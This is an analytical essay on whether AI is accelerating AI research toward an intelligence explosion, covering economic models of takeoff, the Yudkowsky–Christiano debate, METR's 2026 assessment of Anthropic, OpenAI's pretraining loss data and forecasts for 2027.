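Tadepalli's model starts before full automation and separates two ways in which AI can get better at research. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both of these conditions:

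*λη > β* and *λμ > (1 − σ) × β*

Here *η* sets how quickly efficiency rises with technology, and *μ* sets how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. The parameter *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them. If *σ* is 0, total research can be at most ten times what people could do alone. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, a developer has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

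Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated AI's capability from the length of the tasks it can finish half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has recently doubled about every 131 days, and slightly under half of that growth came from better software. In the paper's baseline, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. On this basis, capability is improving about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires. The method assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length, but a few short tasks that are hard to automate could hold up the rest.

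To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of runs. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends heavily on one input, the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs where efficiency progress was slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it was fastest.

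### Whether experiments run short of computing power

The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. Suppose a useful experiment always takes 1 per cent as much computing power as the largest training run. If a laboratory can run a hundred of these in three months, its twenty million AI researchers would have to share those hundred. The limit will be the same after its software becomes a thousand times more efficient, because its largest training run will have become more ambitious too.

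Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, experiments of this kind would rule out a software intelligence explosion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better prediction methods would let them do more with fewer chips. Nobody yet knows whether the experiments that matter most must grow with the largest models. The same paper cites work by Davidson and others, which found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome bottlenecks. That route would have to wait for new chips, so it gives less reason to expect a sudden change.

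AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, though Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough for an explosion.

### A critical point or a gradual handover

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI's ability to improve itself may have a critical point, as a nuclear chain reaction does. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he pointed to the huge difference between a reaction in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average and one in which it leads to 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. If self-improvement works this way, a small change in design could determine whether an AI's improvements die out or keep leading to more.

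Christiano replied that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If people take a year to double AI's abilities, an AI that could do it alone in a year would match them, so he saw no reason to think AI would take over the research only once it could do it in ten seconds. He suggested that AI might first double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and again three months after that.

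He thinks that much weaker systems can also improve themselves, but extremely slowly. He said that even GPT-3 could eventually improve itself without limit if engineers spent about five person-years getting it started, though it might take billions of years and would need computers that never broke down. Ngo found this hard to believe. A model that sometimes produces a useful idea about AI may still be unable to run a process in which each improvement leads to a bigger one.

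The neutron example is good evidence for a critical point but weaker evidence for a sudden takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends on how long each round takes. Ten thousand rounds take ten seconds at a millisecond each, but 2,500 years if each needs a three-month training run. In the research equation with *β* at 1, moving *λη* from 0.999 to 1.001 shortens the next doubling by only about 0.1 per cent. Crossing the threshold determines whether progress eventually explodes or fades, but hardly anyone would notice the change at first. Christiano's reply therefore seems right as long as AI gets better at research gradually and each round takes months.

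Yudkowsky doubts that AI will get better at research so gradually. One reader of the debate compared his idea of AGI to a steam locomotive that provides no power until somebody fits the last part. Another replied that the first steam engines were inefficient pumps, which engineers improved for decades before an engine could move its own weight.

The research equation fits both views. A gradualist expects *δ*, *λ*, *β* and *η* to change slowly, which would make weaker AIs a fair guide to how fast stronger ones will improve. A catastrophist can accept the same equation but expect a new algorithm to change one of those numbers suddenly. If it made *δ* 50 times larger, a doubling that would have taken a year would take about a week. The estimates from 2026 can't rule this out, because they extrapolate from past rates of progress.

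The two views also differ on what more computing power would achieve. Under the equation, with *λ* at 1, doubling the number of chips that run AI researchers halves the time to every later advance. At a ratio of 1.2, the 7.7 years fall to less than four. At 0.8, the next few doublings also come twice as fast, but growth still fades because extra chips don't change the ratio. For the same reason, restricting chips would delay an explosion but might not prevent it. If the missing ingredient is a new algorithm, extra chips may do little until somebody finds it.

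## The record of AI progress to the end of 2026

Both sides can accept the same research equation, so forecasters have looked in AI's own record for signs of a jump. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was an early test case.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Two years earlier Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, had guessed that computers were about ten years from winning such a match. By that guess AlphaGo was eight years early. This was a bigger jump than chess programs had ever made, but just short of what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity.

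In DeepMind's tests before the match, AlphaGo was rated about 2,890 on a single machine, and the best rival program about 1,930. On that scale, a player 400 points ahead should win ten games for every loss, so a 960-point lead means about 250 wins per loss. Running AlphaGo on more than 20 times as many processors added only 250 points, so most of its lead over other programs didn't depend on the huge computer DeepMind used for the match.

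Christiano explained AlphaGo's jump by the arrival of a large laboratory in a field of small teams, while Yudkowsky attributed it to a little new technology and a lack of rivals. The match doesn't show which explanation is right, because the money, hardware and ideas all arrived together. But if Christiano is right, such jumps should become rarer once large laboratories are working on everything that matters. By 2026, large laboratories were spending enormous sums on the same kind of AI, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had let outsiders see some of their internal data.

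### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times.

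Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the estimate. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. To put those models on the same timeline as public ones, they used the day most Anthropic employees got access.

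Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

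Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so a return to the industry's normal pace would look like an acceleration.

Readers can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it withheld details that could help competitors go faster. The public figures alone support the claim that progress accelerated, but not a precise estimate of how much. Anyone who quotes "twice as fast" is partly relying on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence.

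### One jump or a steeper slope

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of larger models. It scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's index than the company's best model two months earlier, judging from a published chart. Before October 2025 the index had been rising by about 15 points a year. By AI Impacts' formula, Mythos arrived a little over four months early (8 ÷ 15 of a year, minus two months). That is a tiny discontinuity by historical standards, though measuring in years of progress makes jumps in a fast-moving field look small.

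Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that METR's addition of Anthropic's unreleased models, which kept improving after Mythos, undercut the claim that Mythos was a single step and the underlying pace had not changed. He thinks the claim was valid before then, based on public models alone. Evidence of acceleration before Mythos was weak. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the last big model before Mythos was on the existing trend, or only slightly above it, in the length of task it could complete.

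The data also fit a jump combined with a milder acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without Anthropic's mid-sized models and found that it matched a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting research raised this to 1.69. dprkay tentatively estimated that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern might be noise, and the index may tend to produce straight lines because people keep designing new benchmarks in response to new models.

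These readings imply the same position for Anthropic's models today but different forecasts for 2027. If part of the past year's gain came from a one-time move to larger models, extending the average slope will overestimate the next year's gain.

Anthropic's pace of progress did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled. This may be a delayed benefit from reasoning models rather than a result of AI speeding up research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, in mid-to-late 2024. The cause was the reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup.

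Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found a similar pattern across the industry. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures, and reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Anthropic's pace should now hold steady at about double if nostalgebraist is right, but keep rising if AI labour is the main cause.

### What else rose at Anthropic

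METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was growing, but it had also been growing before the acceleration. Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, one called it the biggest factor and another put it among the top two.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. In informal polls, staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

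In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debates and now works at METR, calculated how much extra labour such a speed-up would need. Cotra treated capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. For example, if each had accounted for half of past progress, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

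Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra's final guess was about ten times the labour.

If a tenfold increase in research labour doubles the pace of progress, each doubling of labour raises the pace by only about 23 per cent. Returns to research effort at Anthropic would then be falling steeply, but progress would still be accelerating because AI adds labour much faster than hiring could.

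The tenfold figure is shaky. Anthropic reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as much code by mid-2026. If coding made up half of a researcher's work, and extra code could only partly substitute for the rest, the same square-root rule would give a speed-up of about 2.8 times. Even that may be too high, since AI tends to write more code than a person would for the same job. Anthropic also says that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-defined experiment but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue, so an AI can evidently be useful for research despite an obvious weakness.

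### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that all developers track it. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means that the model predicts text better.

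GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model assigned to the correct fragment of text rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses loss data for 13 models tested on unpublished text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

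This too is a change of slope. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so by November OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. It got there through several successive models, but the sevenfold change in rate is much bigger than Anthropic's, and extending the 2022–2025 line would have given a very poor forecast for 2026.

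But the old line was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of OpenAI's gains came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the sudden improvement came from effort that had built up over time. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After the company fixed its problems, it could apply all those ideas together on much larger computers.

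If gw's account is right, a chart of loss against effort might show no break. Nobody outside OpenAI can draw that chart, because the company did not publish the computing power used for each model, a figure Raschka would like to see. The account is plausible and does not depend on any contribution from AI researchers. It also describes the kind of surge that Christiano said could produce a jump over time without changing returns to effort.

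The measurement itself has problems. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can affect the score. It also admits that the test text is short. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall.

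More surprisingly, OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broader indices, ECI and METR's own capability index, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December, which hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. Loss measures the prediction of one fragment of text at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands of fragments before it gives an answer. Until somebody tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold figure describes one stage of training at one company and is weak evidence of how quickly AI in general is becoming more capable.

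### Algorithms or computing power

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had caused most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated how many it used. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

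In 2024 Epoch AI credited 60 to 95 per cent of the gains in language models to more computing power and data, and only 5 to 40 per cent to new algorithms. The two claims cover different years and may also rest on different ways of counting data. A later analysis by Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data, which an outsider could easily count either with computing power and data or with algorithms.

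That analysis also raises the possibility that much of the measured gain comes from a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, both camps are partly right about algorithms. The insights are few and large, as catastrophists expect, but the gain from each grows gradually as developers buy more hardware, so progress looks smooth. It would also be hard to separate the gain due to the insights from the gain due to the hardware.

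If Kaplan is right, the size of a training run has become a poor measure of effort. A company could keep its training runs the same size and still progress quickly by running more experiments, and a government that limited only the largest runs would slow AI progress less than it hoped.

### A new test and old theorems

Some individual results in 2026 looked much more sudden. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments whose rules an AI has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent (*ARC-AGI-3*). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

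A steady improvement could produce such a leap. Suppose the odds that a model solves an environment double every month. A score of 1 per cent in March would become about 14 per cent in July and 72 per cent in November, so most of the gain in score would come in the second half. The designers also chose puzzles that people could solve and existing models could not. Scores on a test built this way start near zero, with no earlier trend to compare them with, and once the test is public, developers have a reason to work on it. The 30-point difference between the two setups came from adapting the test conditions while the model stayed the same.

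AI's mathematical results are harder to explain away, because mathematicians chose the problems long before AI could attempt them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs, made up a smaller share of AI's results than of recent human ones.

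By AI Impacts' formula, getting more than 34 years' worth of solutions in six months puts progress at least 33 years ahead of trend. That is a moderate discontinuity in a measure that people had cared about for generations.

This measure counts only solved problems, though, so gradual gains in mathematical ability might not show up until models reach the level that many famous problems require. Effort may also have jumped. A laboratory can set thousands of copies of a model to work on a question that only a few specialists ever studied, so solutions per hour of work may have risen much less than solutions per year.

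OpenAI's smooth loss curve was little help in predicting abilities. The loss at which models would start to succeed at mathematics was clear only afterwards. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not specify what they will be. From 0.76, OpenAI would need five or six months to reach that range at the 2026 rate, or about three years at the earlier rate.

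### Forecasts made in November 2026

METR's assessment changed some forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Once such a system exists, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

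They reached similar dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in AI's judgment about research | July to September 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

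The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods rely on Anthropic's recent record, and some use the same staff reports. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

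Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI's work inside the companies. Extending the benchmark trend suggests that on 1 September the best AI could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. Naam's central estimates from the companies' internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap shrinks to 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

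Naam answers several objections, including that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of both companies and that some real tasks are impossible. The second could matter a great deal, because if a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible, even a perfect AI could not succeed at more than 80 per cent of them. Ordinary work still includes the impossible tasks that benchmark designers remove.

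Still, Naam identifies a real weakness in forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as equivalent to ordinary office work. METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR has been trying to make its own tests messier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

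Both sets of findings can be true. An AI that cannot finish a messy 20-minute task on its own may still speed up a researcher who corrects it every few minutes. But it cannot replace that researcher, and the forecasts for 2027 depend on AI replacing researchers.

### How the earlier predictions have done

Christiano's clearest successful prediction was that AI would begin to speed up AI research while it was still bad at important parts of the job. METR's central estimate is that one company is close to the first of the doublings in research speed that he sketched in 2021. Catastrophists who expected weaker systems to be nearly useless for research now have to explain this speedup, although Yudkowsky can still argue that the decisive jump lies ahead.

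Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which he had thought more likely than Christiano did. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, with AI's help, while world economic growth was far below 7 per cent a year. By the odds the two men gave in 2021, this favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two at most.

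The economy has so far behaved more as Yudkowsky expected, too. Christiano predicted that world output would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Output grew by about 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026. If AI became able to transform the economy at the end of 2028, output would have to grow by about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by then. His prediction may still come true if the transformation comes later or takes longer to spread. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, Christiano's prediction will probably fail even though AI's abilities improved continuously.

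The record is mixed on Christiano's claim that progress gets smoother as a field grows. The jumps seem to have shrunk when measured in years of progress. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would have taken about a year and a half at Anthropic's old rate, and the two models came out 11 months apart, so o3 was only about half a year early. AlphaGo was perhaps eight years early. But this comparison makes his claim look stronger than it is, because far more changed in a year of AI progress in 2025 than in a year of progress in computer Go.

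The combined data from all developers supports his view better. Anthropic's slope rose 1.9-fold, but the estimated rise for all developers is only 1.4-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times, so the best available model improved more evenly than either company's own models. This is what he and Shulman expected from a crowded field. A funder who backs the whole industry should therefore see steadier returns than one who backs a single laboratory.

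Christiano had expected surges like OpenAI's to become rarer as AI grew, so the size of this one counts against him. OpenAI, one of the richest laboratories in a crowded field, made little progress in pretraining for almost three years, then moved seven times as fast. If gw is right about the cause, OpenAI left a large and valuable opportunity unused until it solved its own technical problems.

Trend extrapolation has also done badly. The AI Futures Project's model, which was built on smooth curves, missed the pace of 2026 within three months. Progress can be continuous without being predictable, so this failure does not show that Yudkowsky is right about a jump, but it does make gradualists' promise of ample warning less reassuring.
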